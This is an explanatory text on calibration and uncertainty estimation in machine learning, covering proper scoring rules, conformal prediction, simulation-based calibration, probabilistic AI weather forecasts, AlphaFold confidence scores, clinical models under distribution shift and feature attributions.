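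Neural networks are often poorly calibrated, even though most are trained on the log score, which is a proper score. One reason, which Guo and colleagues found, is that a network that already classifies nearly all its training cases correctly can still improve its training score by raising its confidence. Late in training on CIFAR-100, the log score on new images got worse while the error rate fell from 29% to 27%. A proper score encourages honest probabilities on the cases it is averaged over, which here were the training set.

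For a numerical outcome, such as length of stay, the usual choice is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). Let *F*(*z*) be the predicted probability that the outcome is at most *z*, and let *y* be the actual outcome. Then

CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*z*) − 1[*y* ≤ *z*])² d*z*

where the bracket equals 1 if *y* is at most *z* and 0 otherwise. At each *z* the integrand is the Brier score of one yes-or-no forecast ("out within *z* days"), so the CRPS adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold and is proper for the same reason. It has the units of the outcome, and for a forecast that is a single number it equals the absolute error. A forecast that gives even odds to stays of 4 and 8 days scores 1 day for any outcome between them. A flat prediction of 6 days scores 0 if it is exactly right and 2 if the patient leaves after 4 days.

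### Temperature scaling

A classifier computes a raw score *z*, called a logit, for each class, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities in proportion to exp(*z*). Temperature scaling divides every logit by one number *T* before this step. The developer freezes the network and chooses the *T* that gives the best log score on held-out cases with known labels. With logits of 4, 2 and 0, the top class gets 87% at *T* = 1 and 67% at *T* = 2. The order of the classes stays the same, so the model makes the same predictions with different confidence. *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024) calls temperature scaling arguably the most common calibration method, and notes that the fitted *T* is typically above 1 because networks are commonly overconfident.

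Guo and colleagues compared temperature scaling with more flexible corrections. Histogram binning replaces the confidence in each bin with a frequency observed in held-out data. Matrix scaling applies a general linear transformation to the logits. The table lists the ECE for four of their networks.

| Data and network | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Histogram binning | Matrix scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
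| CIFAR-100, 110 layers | 16.5% | 1.3% | 2.7% | 25.5% |
| Photographs of 200 bird species, 50 layers | 9.2% | 1.9% | 4.3% | 21.1% |
| ImageNet photographs, 152 layers | 5.5% | 1.9% | 4.4% | did not converge |
| Reuters articles | 0.9% | 0.9% | 1.8% | 1.6% |

On CIFAR-100, matrix scaling fits about 10,000 parameters to 5,000 held-out images, and it overfits. Temperature scaling needed only one parameter there because the network was overconfident by a similar factor nearly everywhere. One parameter cannot correct errors that differ between groups. In the two-hospital example, the model needs more confidence at one hospital and less at the other, but any single *T* moves both in the same direction. Temperature scaling also assumes that the held-out cases come from the same population as future ones.

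### Testing a posterior when nobody knows the true value

These scores require an outcome that somebody eventually observes. A posterior often concerns a quantity that nobody ever will, such as the true repayment rate of a type of applicant. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, get around this by making up the truth. Their procedure has five steps:

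1. Draw a parameter value from the prior.
2. Simulate a dataset using that value.
3. Run the inference program on the simulated data and draw *L* samples from the posterior it computes.
4. Count how many of the samples lie below the value from the first step. This count, between 0 and *L*, is the rank of the true value.
5. Repeat many times and plot a histogram of the ranks.

The lender in the previous section treats every repayment rate as equally likely, so the first draw might be 0.62. Seven of ten applicants simulated at that rate might repay. If 34 of 99 posterior samples lie below 0.62, the rank is 34.

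If the program is correct, every rank from 0 to 99 is equally likely. The simulated data could have come from any parameter value in the posterior, so given the data, the true value is one more draw from the same distribution as the samples. *Machine Learning Techniques for Astrophysics and Cosmology* (2026) describes this as a guessing game in which someone mixes the true value in with samples from a perfect posterior, and no strategy can pick it out more often than chance.

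The shape of the histogram shows what has gone wrong. If the computed posteriors are too narrow, the true value often falls outside all the samples, so the lowest and highest ranks are too common and the histogram is U-shaped. If they are too wide, the true value tends to land in the middle of the samples, which produces a hump. A slope means the posteriors are biased. For example, samples that are too low make high ranks too common. Talts and colleagues add a band that contains 99% of the variation expected from chance, and suggest about 20 simulations for each bar. They warn against testing on one simulated dataset, because a correct program can miss the true value when the data are unusual, while a faulty one whose posterior is ten times too wide will appear to succeed.

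Some wrong posteriors still give a flat histogram. The simplest example is a program that ignores the data and always returns the prior. The true value and the samples then all come from the prior, so the ranks are uniform. This resembles the constant 9% forecast, which is calibrated but useless. Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, found that checking subsets of the datasets reveals these errors. With a program of this kind, the ranks were strongly non-uniform among datasets with a high average and among those with a low average, but the two patterns cancelled exactly when the datasets were pooled.

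To fix this, they recommend ranking a quantity that depends on the data as well as the parameters, preferably the likelihood of the data. In their tests on a two-parameter Gaussian model, ranking the likelihood took only a handful of simulations to detect the program that returned the prior, and about 20 to detect a program that ignored one of three observations. When a program ignored one of 20 observations, its posterior was almost right, so the combined likelihood showed only a small discrepancy even after 1,000 simulations.

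Another faulty program gave the correct distribution for each parameter but omitted the correlation between them, as mean-field variational inference does by design. It passed every test on single parameters but failed the test on the likelihood. Modrák and colleagues prove that for any wrong posterior, testing some data-dependent quantity will reveal the error, although computing the one in their proof requires knowing the correct posterior.

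Even a perfect result is evidence only about the computation. The simulated data come from the analyst's own model, so a straight line fitted to a curved relationship would pass, since the simulations would also follow a straight line. The test also averages over the whole prior, so the inference could still fail on the dataset at hand. *Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) addresses this second problem by checking the inference conditional on the observed data.

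### Overconfident posteriors in simulation-based science

In some sciences, researchers can simulate data but cannot compute the likelihood. For example, a program can simulate how an infection with a given transmission rate spreads from person to person, but computing the probability of one particular final pattern would require adding up the probabilities of every course the outbreak could have taken to produce it. Researchers therefore train a neural network on simulated pairs of parameters and data to output an approximate posterior. Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021), in *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, tested how reliable these approximate posteriors are.

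The study measured expected coverage, which is how often, across simulated datasets, the smallest region holding, say, 90% of the computed posterior contains the true parameter. It tested several neural methods and two older ones that keep parameters whose simulated data resemble the observations. The seven test problems included black-hole masses, the spread of an infection and the effect of dark matter on streams of stars. Every method was overconfident on at least one problem, meaning its regions contained the true parameter less often than they should have. Overconfidence was worst with few simulations, but using many did not guarantee that it would disappear.

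Hermans and colleagues regard overconfidence as more harmful than excess caution, because a region that is too small can lead scientists to reject the true value, while one that is too large only fails to exclude some wrong values. They found that a deep ensemble of five networks had consistently higher coverage than its average member, though it could still be overconfident. Training each member on a random resample of the data did not always help, which they suggest may be because each network had too little distinct data.

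The test also took much more computation for some methods than for others. Some networks learn to handle any dataset, so the team could check them on at least 5,000 new simulations without retraining. Other methods approximate the posterior for one dataset at a time. These can need fewer simulations for a single answer, but to test them the team had to repeat the whole procedure 300 times for each setting. The first group took about 200 days of processor time on average and the second about 2,800.

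Overconfidence has persisted in later methods. Regier (2026), in *Cross-Fitting for Neural Posterior Estimation*, traces it to training on the log score, which improves without limit as the network concentrates probability on the training points. Stopping training early avoids the extreme case but leaves the centre of the posterior underfitted and its width overfitted. Regier instead fits the centre on part of the simulations and learns the spread from errors on the rest. In experiments, this gave better log scores on new data and usually better calibration. The gains were largest with many dimensions and few simulations.

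A posterior equal to the prior passes the expected coverage test, just as it passes the rank histogram test. Lemos, Coogan and colleagues (2023), in *Sampling-Based Accuracy Testing of Posterior Estimators for General Inference*, designed a test that in theory avoids this weakness. It draws a ball around a reference point in parameter space, just large enough to reach the true value, and records the fraction of posterior samples inside. For a correct posterior, these fractions are uniformly distributed. Lemos and colleagues also prove that if coverage is correct for every way of choosing the reference point as a function of the data, the posterior is correct. The reference points must depend on the data, because otherwise a posterior equal to the prior would pass this test too.

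*Coverage is not enough* (2026) notes that the test is limited in practice by the finite number of simulations, posterior samples and reference points. Errors can also cancel out when averaged over datasets. Local checks avoid this averaging by testing one particular observation, but they often rely on another trained network. *Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) warns that this network can introduce its own errors. None of these tests detects differences between the simulator and reality.

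Hermans and colleagues also mention a simple correction. If a method's 90% regions contain the truth only 80% of the time, but its 97% regions contain it 90% of the time, one can report the 97% regions as 90% regions. Conformal prediction applies a similar correction to predictions, but it uses real outcomes instead of simulated ones and comes with a proof.

### Split conformal prediction

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes the standard version of conformal prediction. A developer fits a model on one part of the data and sets the other part aside for calibration. For each calibration case, the developer computes a score that is large when the prediction was bad, such as the absolute difference between the predicted and actual values. For an allowed error rate of α and *n* calibration cases, the threshold is the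 *k*-th smallest score, where *k* is (1 − α)(*n* + 1) rounded up. The prediction for a new case is the set of all outcomes whose score would not exceed the threshold.

With 99 calibration patients and an error target of 10%, *k* is 0.9 × 100 = 90. Suppose the model predicts how far a drug will lower blood pressure, and the 90th smallest error is 6 mmHg. A new patient with a predicted drop of 12 mmHg gets the interval from 6 to 18 mmHg.

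The proof assumes only that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Independent draws from one population satisfy this. If there are no ties, the new patient's unknown score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 (the smallest) to 100 among all 100 scores. The interval contains the outcome exactly when fewer than 90 calibration scores lie below the new score, which means that its rank is 90 or lower. The probability of coverage is therefore 90/100. In general it is *k*/(*n* + 1), which is at least 1 − α, and ties can only raise it.

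The same symmetry makes the ranks uniform in simulation-based calibration, but here it involves real outcomes, so the argument doesn't require the model to be right. A poor model still gets 90% coverage, but with wide intervals. If there are too few calibration cases, the method gives no useful answer. With eight cases and a target miss rate of 10%, for example, *k* is 9, but there is no ninth score, so the interval is infinite.

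The 90% coverage is also an average over possible calibration sets. Long-run coverage varies around 90% from one set of 99 patients to another, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. With sets of 999 patients, the standard deviation is about 1 point.

The proof works for any score that the developer fixes before looking at the calibration data, and the score determines the form of the prediction. For a classifier, a simple score is 1 minus the probability given to the true class. If the threshold is 0.85, the prediction set contains every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%. A patient with probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10% gets a set containing the first two diagnoses. If the model spreads its probability evenly over twelve diagnoses, the set is empty. The guarantee allows this, but an empty set doesn't help a doctor. Another score adds up the probabilities from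 the most likely class down to the true one, which tends to give larger sets to harder cases.

In regression, the basic score gives every patient an interval of the same width. Dividing each error by an estimate of how much the outcome varies for similar patients makes the intervals wider where that estimate is larger. Conformalised quantile regression starts with a model that predicts two percentiles, such as the 5th and 95th, and scores how far the outcome falls outside them. The score is negative for outcomes between the two, so calibration can narrow intervals that were too wide as well as widen ones that were too narrow. The same coverage argument applies to scores devised for generated text.

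### Coverage for groups and individuals

The guarantee applies to the population as a whole, not to each group within it. Suppose the intervals contain the true value for 95% of the patients in a group that makes up nine tenths of the population, and for only 45% of the rest. Overall coverage is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%, as promised. Out of 1,000 patients, the intervals miss the true value for 100, and 55 of those are among the 100 patients in the smaller group. An auditor who checks only overall coverage would find nothing wrong, as with the straight line fitted to a curve in the previous section.

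A patient would rather have 95% coverage for people exactly like them, but Vovk, and later Lei and Wasserman, proved that no useful method can guarantee this without assumptions about the distribution. When features vary continuously, any method that guarantees coverage at every input without such assumptions must give intervals of infinite expected length at almost every input. This happens because a finite dataset almost never contains a second patient with exactly the same features, and unless we assume that outcomes vary smoothly with features, we can't guarantee anything about this patient from the outcomes of similar ones.

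Barber and colleagues examined a weaker guarantee, 95% coverage in every subgroup that makes up at least 10% of the population. A method can meet it by aiming for 99.5% coverage overall, because even if all the misses fell in one such subgroup, its error rate would be at most 0.5% / 10% = 5%. The resulting intervals are very wide, but Barber and colleagues prove that essentially no method can produce narrower ones if the guarantee must hold for every possible subgroup of that size. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) lists similar impossibility results for estimating the average or median outcome at a given input.

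Useful guarantees are possible for subgroups chosen in advance. The group-wise method sets a separate threshold for each group, such as men under 25, so the original proof applies within each one. It assumes that cases are exchangeable within each group and nobody chose the groups by looking at the calibration errors. Each group also needs enough calibration patients. With a 10% error target, a group with nine must use its largest error as the threshold, and a group with eight gets infinite intervals. Where groups overlap, Barber and colleagues give each patient the largest threshold among the groups they belong to. They show that this stays efficient if the collection of groups is simple relative to the amount of data.

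Group-wise thresholds do not help when the population changes. If young patients make up 10% of the calibration data but 30% of the patients at a new clinic, weighted conformal prediction gives each young calibration patient a weight of 3 and each older one a weight of about 0.78. The threshold becomes the smallest score for which the cases at or below it hold at least 90% of the total weight, which includes the new patient's own weight. This restores the guarantee if the weights are correct and patients with the same features have the same distribution of outcomes in both places. A new treatment at the clinic would violate the second assumption. Estimated weights make the guarantee approximate, and reweighting cannot account for a type of patient who never appears in the calibration data.

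Adaptive conformal inference drops exchangeability altogether and adjusts the error setting as outcomes arrive. If α is the target and *a*ₜ the setting at step *t*, the update is

*a*ₜ₊₁ = *a*ₜ + γ(α − missₜ)

where missₜ is 1 if the last interval missed and 0 otherwise, and γ is a small step size. With a target of 10% and γ = 0.01, each miss lowers the setting by 0.009, which widens the next interval, and each success raises it by 0.001. Summing the updates over *T* steps shows that the average miss rate differs from α by exactly (*a*₁ − *a*ₜ₊₁)/(γ*T*), with the last setting taken at *t* = *T*. The setting cannot drift far outside the range from 0 to 1, because the method uses infinite intervals when it falls below 0 and empty ones when it rises above 1. After 10,000 predictions, the miss rate is therefore within about one percentage point of the target, whatever the data do.

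That result holds only for the average over time. The method could miss far too many patients in a bad week and offset this by covering everyone in a quiet month. The method also assumes that outcomes arrive promptly and are correct. A ward that learns of transfers within three days could use it, although early treatment would distort some of the recorded outcomes. A lender that waits two years to see whether a loan defaults would always be correcting for errors on loans it made two years earlier.

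## How uncertainty estimates hold up after deployment

An operator who sees outcomes promptly can notice that an uncertainty estimate is too narrow and widen it. Without outcomes, the same fault can last as long as the model is in use. A weather centre learns within days whether a forecast was right, but a hospital may wait two weeks for a sepsis diagnosis, and a biologist may wait years for someone to measure a protein's structure.

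### Weather forecasts

Weather centres express uncertainty with an ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting conditions. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs 50 such forecasts with a physics-based model. If 15 of them predict heavy rain for a town, the estimated chance is 30%.

Machine-learned models now produce ensembles too. *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) describes a diffusion model, the kind of model behind many image generators. The model starts from random noise and gradually refines it into a possible state of the atmosphere 12 hours ahead, given the two preceding states. Thirty of these 12-hour forecasts in sequence make a 15-day forecast, and starting from new noise produces a different one.

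If an ensemble is perfect, the actual weather behaves like one more draw from the distribution that produced its *M* members. If that distribution has variance σ², the actual value varies around the distribution's mean with variance σ² and the ensemble average with variance σ²/*M*, so the expected squared error of the average is σ²(1 + 1/*M*). With 50 members, that is only 2% more than σ². Forecasters therefore divide the members' standard deviation, called the spread, by the typical error of their average. A ratio well below 1 means the ensemble is overconfident. They also plot the rank of the actual value among the members, as in simulation-based calibration but with real weather as the truth.

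In tests on 2019 weather, GenCast's spread-to-skill ratio was usually close to 1 and its rank histograms tended to be flat. Its continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) was significantly better than that of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 97.4% of 1,320 combinations of variable, height and lead time. Price and colleagues also made an ensemble from GraphCast, an earlier single-forecast model, by varying its starting conditions, but that ensemble was consistently overconfident. GraphCast was trained to minimise squared error, which favours forecasts that blur the possible outcomes into an average, and varying the starting conditions did not restore the missing variety.

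Such tests usually take the truth to be an analysis, a weather centre's best reconstruction of the atmosphere from observations and a short forecast. Price and colleagues point out that this favours ensembles that are too narrow at short lead times. Just after the start of a forecast, an ensemble scores best if all its members equal the analysis, even though the analysis has errors.

ECMWF has run its own machine-learned ensemble, AIFS ENS, since July 2025. It is trained to minimise a form of the continuous ranked probability score. Lang and Magnusson, in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, report that it improved on the physics-based ensemble by up to 25% in the upper air, but that its spread there was too wide for a range of variables. They think this is probably because AIFS ENS uses the same variations in starting conditions as the physics-based ensemble, which has larger errors. ECMWF's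 *Known AIFS ENS forecasting issues* gives the example of temperature at 850 hPa, roughly 1.5 km up, on days 2 to 8 of the forecast.

Near the ground, the same version of AIFS ENS was instead strongly overconfident about wind, as was the physics-based ensemble. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (Kocsis and Baran, 2026) compared both models' wind forecasts with measurements from 9,246 weather stations in autumn 2025. AIFS ENS had a CRPS about 4% worse than the physics-based ensemble's, and both scored worse than a baseline that used only each station's 50 most recent observations. Some of this is because AIFS ENS predicts wind on a grid with cells about 30 km across, while a station measures it at a single point. An auditor could therefore correctly find AIFS ENS underconfident or overconfident, depending on the variable and the measurements chosen as truth.

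Kocsis and Baran were able to remove most of the overconfidence because observations soon became available to compare with the forecasts. For each new forecast, they fitted a statistical correction to the previous 60 days of forecasts and observations. After this correction, the physics-based ensemble kept a significant advantage mainly in the first few days of the forecast.

A good continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) does not guarantee good coverage, meaning that a model's prediction intervals contain the actual value as often as they should. Asch, Rossellini and colleagues (2026) tested the temperature and rainfall forecasts of three weather models from 2022 to 2024 in *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction*. The models were GenCast, AIFS ENS and NeuralGCM, which combines physics with machine learning. In most cases, their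 90% intervals for five days ahead contained the actual value less than 90% of the time. A larger ensemble would not solve this, because extra members would come from the same flawed distribution.

Asch and colleagues corrected the intervals with a version of adaptive conformal inference that waits five days for each outcome. Average coverage came within 1 percentage point of the target in days and within 0.1 points after about a month, with almost no change in the CRPS. But the method corrects each place and variable separately, so it loses the relationships between them. A flood forecaster can't use the corrected intervals to find the chance of heavy rain in two neighbouring valleys on the same day.

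Coverage was worse for all three models on days when the temperature or rainfall exceeded the 95th percentile for that place and date. The correction helped with extreme heat but made little difference to extreme rain. Part of the shortfall comes from choosing the days by their outcome. For example, a forecaster who always gives the historical range from the 5th to the 95th percentile is calibrated, because that range contains the temperature on 90% of all days, but it contains the temperature on none of the days above the 95th percentile. A fairer test of extreme heat warnings would take the days when the model gave a 30% chance of extreme heat and count how many turned out that hot.

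Studies also disagree about how well these models forecast extreme weather. Zhang and colleagues (2026) concluded that physics-based models outperform AI forecasts of record-breaking events. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) finds the opposite for heat, using ensembles from GenCast and Google's WeatherNext 2.

### Newer weather models can still be too confident

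WeatherNext 3 is among the most accurate weather models now in operation. In *WeatherNext 3*, Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (2026) compared it with the second version of AIFS ENS on live forecasts from 1 July to 11 August 2026. Its continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) for upper-air variables was about 10% better on average in the first week. The developers ran this test themselves, and it covered only six weeks. WeatherNext 3's rain probabilities in 2024 were also better calibrated than those of WeatherNext 2 and the physics-based ensemble, which were both overconfident.

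For tropical cyclones, WeatherNext 3 predicted wind speed and storm size slightly more accurately than its predecessor, but the spread of its forecasts was generally further below their error. Rasp and colleagues suggest that the larger network may have overfitted the cyclone data. More generally, they write, a model trained on the CRPS learns a spread that matches its errors on the training data, but its errors on new weather are larger, so the spread is too small.

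To counter this, Rasp and colleagues changed how dropout works. In training, all members of an ensemble share the same pattern of switched-off units, so the network cannot rely on dropout to create spread. In forecasting, each member gets its own pattern, which adds spread beyond what the network learned. WeatherNext 3 uses two separately trained networks for its epistemic uncertainty, down from four in WeatherNext 2, and they found that dropout was important for preserving the spread.

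A training objective that improves calibration can reduce realism. HRRRCast, a regional model for the United States, uses diffusion, as GenCast does. *Towards operational data-driven regional weather forecasting* (2026) found its ensemble too narrow for many variables and lead times. A version trained on the CRPS came much closer to the correct spread. The developers still see advantages in the diffusion model because it produces sharper, more coherent storms, which matter for hazardous-weather warnings.

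These models are also vulnerable to changes in their input data, as the ward models were. AIFS starts each forecast from the analysis of ECMWF's physics-based system. *Implementation of AIFS v2* (Clare, Hahner and colleagues) reports that when ECMWF tested the first version of AIFS on the analysis from an upcoming upgrade to that system, errors in temperature two metres above the ground rose by up to 20%. ECMWF trained the second version further on data from the upgraded system, which removed the problem apart from a small loss in the Arctic. It then replaced both systems on 12 May 2026. ECMWF could find and fix the fault before release because it had test data from the new system and could score forecasts made from it.

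*Medium-range forecast skill of 2m temperature in the IFS and AIFS* (Haiden, 2026) shows that, over large areas, the spread of an ensemble can also warn an auditor of a bad forecast. For forecasts five days ahead, temperature errors tended to be larger on days when the spread was wider, and the spread of AIFS ENS matched the error more closely than that of the physics-based ensemble. This is good evidence for using the spread to judge a regional forecast, but weaker evidence for using it to judge the forecast for a single town.

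### Protein structures

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shape of a protein, gives each amino acid in the chain a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT. The score estimates the share of distances between nearby atoms that will agree with an experiment, averaged over four tolerances from 0.5 to 4 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), so a score of 90 does not mean a 90% chance of being right. Biologists usually treat scores above 90 as very high confidence and scores below 50 as very low.

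AlphaFold's confidence score helps predict how accurate its protein structures are. In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) compared the score with the measured agreement between predicted and experimental structures for 10,795 protein chains and found a correlation of 0.76. A biologist can use the score to decide which parts of a prediction to ignore.

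In *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination*, Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2024) tested AlphaFold's most confident predictions more strictly. They compared predictions directly with electron-density maps from X-ray experiments, because published structures are themselves interpretations of such maps. Many predictions matched closely. But even in the most confident parts, errors were about twice as large as those in experimental structures, and about 10% of these parts had errors too large for detailed work such as drug design.

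pLDDT does not measure some of these errors. The score covers only local structure, so both halves of a protein can score above 90 even when AlphaFold has placed them at the wrong angle to each other. AlphaFold reports a separate estimate for that kind of error. The version that Terwilliger and colleagues tested also does not account for drugs or other small molecules that bind to a protein and can change its shape, so a prediction might be right for the protein alone but wrong for the protein in the experiment.

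Feedback on AlphaFold's predictions is incomplete as well as slow, because some proteins are much easier to measure than others. A test against X-ray maps covers only proteins that form crystals, so it gives little evidence about the error rate among flexible proteins that don't crystallize.

### Sepsis alerts and tissue slides at outside hospitals

Hundreds of US hospitals were already using the first version of Epic's sepsis model when Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. They examined 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The AUROC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the alert threshold they studied, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%), and 12% of its alerts were correct. It caught a third of the sepsis cases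 and missed the other 1,709. The model was also poorly calibrated, so a doctor could not have relied on either its ranking of patients or its risk estimates.

Epic has since replaced the model with one that hospitals can train on their own patients. The second version achieved an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 at four sites, well above the first version's 0.63. However, the two studies had different patients and defined and timed sepsis differently, so the gap doesn't reflect only improvement in the model. Each locally trained model also needs to be checked separately, because good results at one hospital are weaker evidence about another when the two models have learned from different records.

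An uncertainty threshold has sometimes worked at outside hospitals without adjustment. In *Uncertainty-informed deep learning models enable high-confidence predictions for digital histopathology*, Dolezal, Srisuwananukorn and colleagues (2022) trained networks to distinguish two types of lung cancer in tissue images. They estimated uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout and set the threshold for a "high-confidence" prediction using only the training data. On two large external datasets from multiple institutions, the high-confidence predictions were more accurate than the full set. The threshold also remained useful on cancers from other organs, which the networks had not seen in training.

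This was a stronger test than many because the threshold was set without using the outside hospital's results, and a new hospital would have no results of its own to set one with. However, the test covered only one well-defined distinction that is visible in the tissue. Sepsis is harder because doctors disagree about when it begins and their treatment changes the outcome.

### Why confidence and accuracy come apart under shift

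In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019) studied distribution shift under controlled conditions. They trained image classifiers on clean pictures and tested them on copies with 16 types of corruption, such as blur and noise, each at five levels of severity. They also tested models on rotated handwritten digits and on inputs from entirely different datasets. They compared single networks, temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout, variational inference and deep ensembles, and ran further tests on text, genetic sequences and advertising data.

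As the shift grew, accuracy fell and every method's uncertainty estimates got worse. Good calibration on clean images did not predict good calibration on corrupted ones. Temperature scaling worked well on the clean test set but fell behind other methods as the corruption became severe, because the developer had chosen its one parameter using clean data. Deep ensembles performed best overall, and five members gave most of the benefit.

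The simplest reason for this pattern is that a model's confidence can fall by less than its accuracy. Suppose a classifier is right 90% of the time with an average confidence of 90%. If a new camera reduces its accuracy to 70%, its average confidence must also fall to 70% for the model to stay calibrated. If confidence falls only to 82%, the model is overconfident by 12 points. Ordinary training doesn't ensure that confidence falls by the right amount, because the training data contain no pictures from the new camera. A blurred picture of a dog may produce the same internal features as a cat, in which case the network assigns high confidence to "cat".

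Some shifts don't show up in the inputs. Suppose a second hospital treats infections earlier, which halves the rate of sepsis among patients whose records look the same as those at the first. Any uncertainty estimate based on those records will be the same at both hospitals, although the true risk is half as high at the second. Detavernier and De Bock note more generally that even a model that has learned the training distribution perfectly can't be used to measure how far a new distribution is from the training one without labelled cases from the new one. Their robustness measures don't need such cases, but an auditor still can't tell whether the actual shift is larger than a prediction could withstand.

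Averaging over a posterior can reduce accuracy, as the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo results on corrupted photographs suggested. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues explain why in a follow-up, *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (2021). In the MNIST digits, some pixels near the corners are black, which the network receives as zero, in every training image. The weight on such a pixel is always multiplied by zero, so the data provide no information about it and its posterior equals its prior.

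When a corner pixel is black in every training image, ordinary training with a penalty on large weights pushes the pixel's weights to zero, so the network ignores it. In networks sampled from a Bayesian posterior, these weights instead take random values from the prior. They have no effect until noise in the images gives the corner pixels nonzero values. If 100 such pixels each take the value 0.5 and the prior has a standard deviation of 0.1, they add a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1 × 0.5 × √100 = 0.5 to the input of a unit in the first layer. This amount differs across the sampled networks, and averaging their predictions does not recover the digit.

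The same happens with any weighted sum of inputs that stays constant in the training data. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues propose a prior that keeps weights small in those directions, and it improved accuracy under several shifts. A useful model should still be able to read the digit, as a person can, although one could argue that a Bayesian network is right to be uncertain about pixels it has never seen change.

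*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* found that the newest image classifiers of 2021, particularly those without the convolutional layers of older designs, were among the best calibrated, and that their calibration declined less under shift. Model size and the amount of training data did not fully explain the difference, which suggests that architecture matters. In the weather models, too, spread can track error from day to day. Calibration is therefore less certain to decline under shift than the 2019 experiments suggested, but an operator still needs some outcomes from the new setting to measure any decline.

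### Abstention can widen gaps between groups

Selective prediction usually raises the average accuracy of the answers a model gives. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) measured accuracy within groups on five image and text datasets, including one of chest X-rays. As the models answered fewer cases, average accuracy rose, but the gaps between groups often widened, and accuracy fell in some groups.

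This can happen when a model relies on a spurious feature. In another of the datasets, most water birds appear against water backgrounds. A classifier that relies on the background will give wrong answers with high confidence for many water birds photographed on land. Removing the uncertain cases keeps these errors and removes some of the correct answers for the same group.

Jones and colleagues analyse the effect using each prediction's margin, which is positive when the prediction is right and negative when it is wrong. Its absolute value is the model's confidence. Suppose the margins in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the model answers only when its confidence is at least 1.

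| Average margin in the group | Accuracy if the model answers everything | Share answered with the threshold | Accuracy on those answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 52% | 96% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 33% | 68% |
| −0.25 | 40% | 33% | 32% |

For a bell curve, abstention raises accuracy in a group that starts above 50% and lowers it in one that starts below. If nine tenths of the cases come from a group with 84% accuracy and one tenth from a group with 40%, the threshold raises overall accuracy from 80% to 91%. An auditor who sees only the overall figure would conclude that abstention works, although a larger share of the model's answers for the smaller group are now wrong. Even a group that starts at 60% falls further behind the 84% group, from 24 points to 27.

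A stricter threshold for the disadvantaged group would not fix this. If the group's accuracy without abstention is below 50%, a higher threshold lowers it further, because the most confident predictions are wrong most often. Jones and colleagues instead trained the model to minimise the error of the worst-performing group, a method called group distributionally robust optimisation, until the groups had similar accuracy without abstention. Abstention then improved accuracy for every group. The method needs group labels during training, and the developer has to know in advance which groups matter.

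*Fair Selective Classification via Sufficiency* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2021) aims to train a confidence score that means the same thing in every group, so that among predictions with a given score, the same share is correct in each group. The paper proves that under this condition, abstention improves performance in all groups. The condition can hold on the training population and fail after a shift, so an operator would still need to measure accuracy and the answer rate for each group at the threshold in use. This requires known outcomes from every group, and the smallest groups have the fewest.

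## How feature attributions are computed and what follows from them

Feature attributions are meant to show what an uncertainty estimate can miss, such as a model's reliance on a hospital's mark in an X-ray. But different methods calculate different quantities, so a score that is correct for one question about a model can be badly misleading for another.

### Gradients and Integrated Gradients

The simplest attribution is the gradient. For a model *f* and an input *x*, the score of feature *j* is ∂*f*/∂*x*ⱼ, the rate at which the output changes when feature *j* changes slightly and the other features stay fixed. One backward pass through the network computes the gradients for all features, using the same calculation as in training.

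The gradient at *x* describes the model only near *x*. Suppose a credit score rises steadily from 0 to 1 as income rises from £0 to £50,000, and stays at 1 above that. For an applicant who earns £80,000, the gradient with respect to income is zero, even though income is the only reason the score is high.

Integrated Gradients, the method of *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), deals with this by comparing the input with a baseline *x*′. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance the feature has moved:

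IGⱼ = (*x*ⱼ − *x*′ⱼ) ∫₀¹ ∂*f*/∂*x*ⱼ (*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′)) dα

Software replaces the integral with an average over perhaps 20 points on the line. With a baseline of zero income, the gradient in the example is 0.02 per £1,000 for the first five eighths of the path and zero afterwards, so the average is 0.0125. Multiplying by 80 gives income a score of 1, which is the entire credit score.

Integrated gradients satisfies completeness, meaning that the scores of all the features add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′), the model's output on the input *x* minus its output on the baseline *x*′. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) explains that completeness lets a user read each score as a share of this difference. Software for images often uses a black picture as the baseline. A pixel that is also black in the input then gets a score of exactly zero, because *x*ⱼ − *x*′ⱼ is zero. On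 a chest X-ray, the air around a collapsed lung appears dark, so a black baseline gives little credit to the region a radiologist would look at.

### LIME and Shapley values

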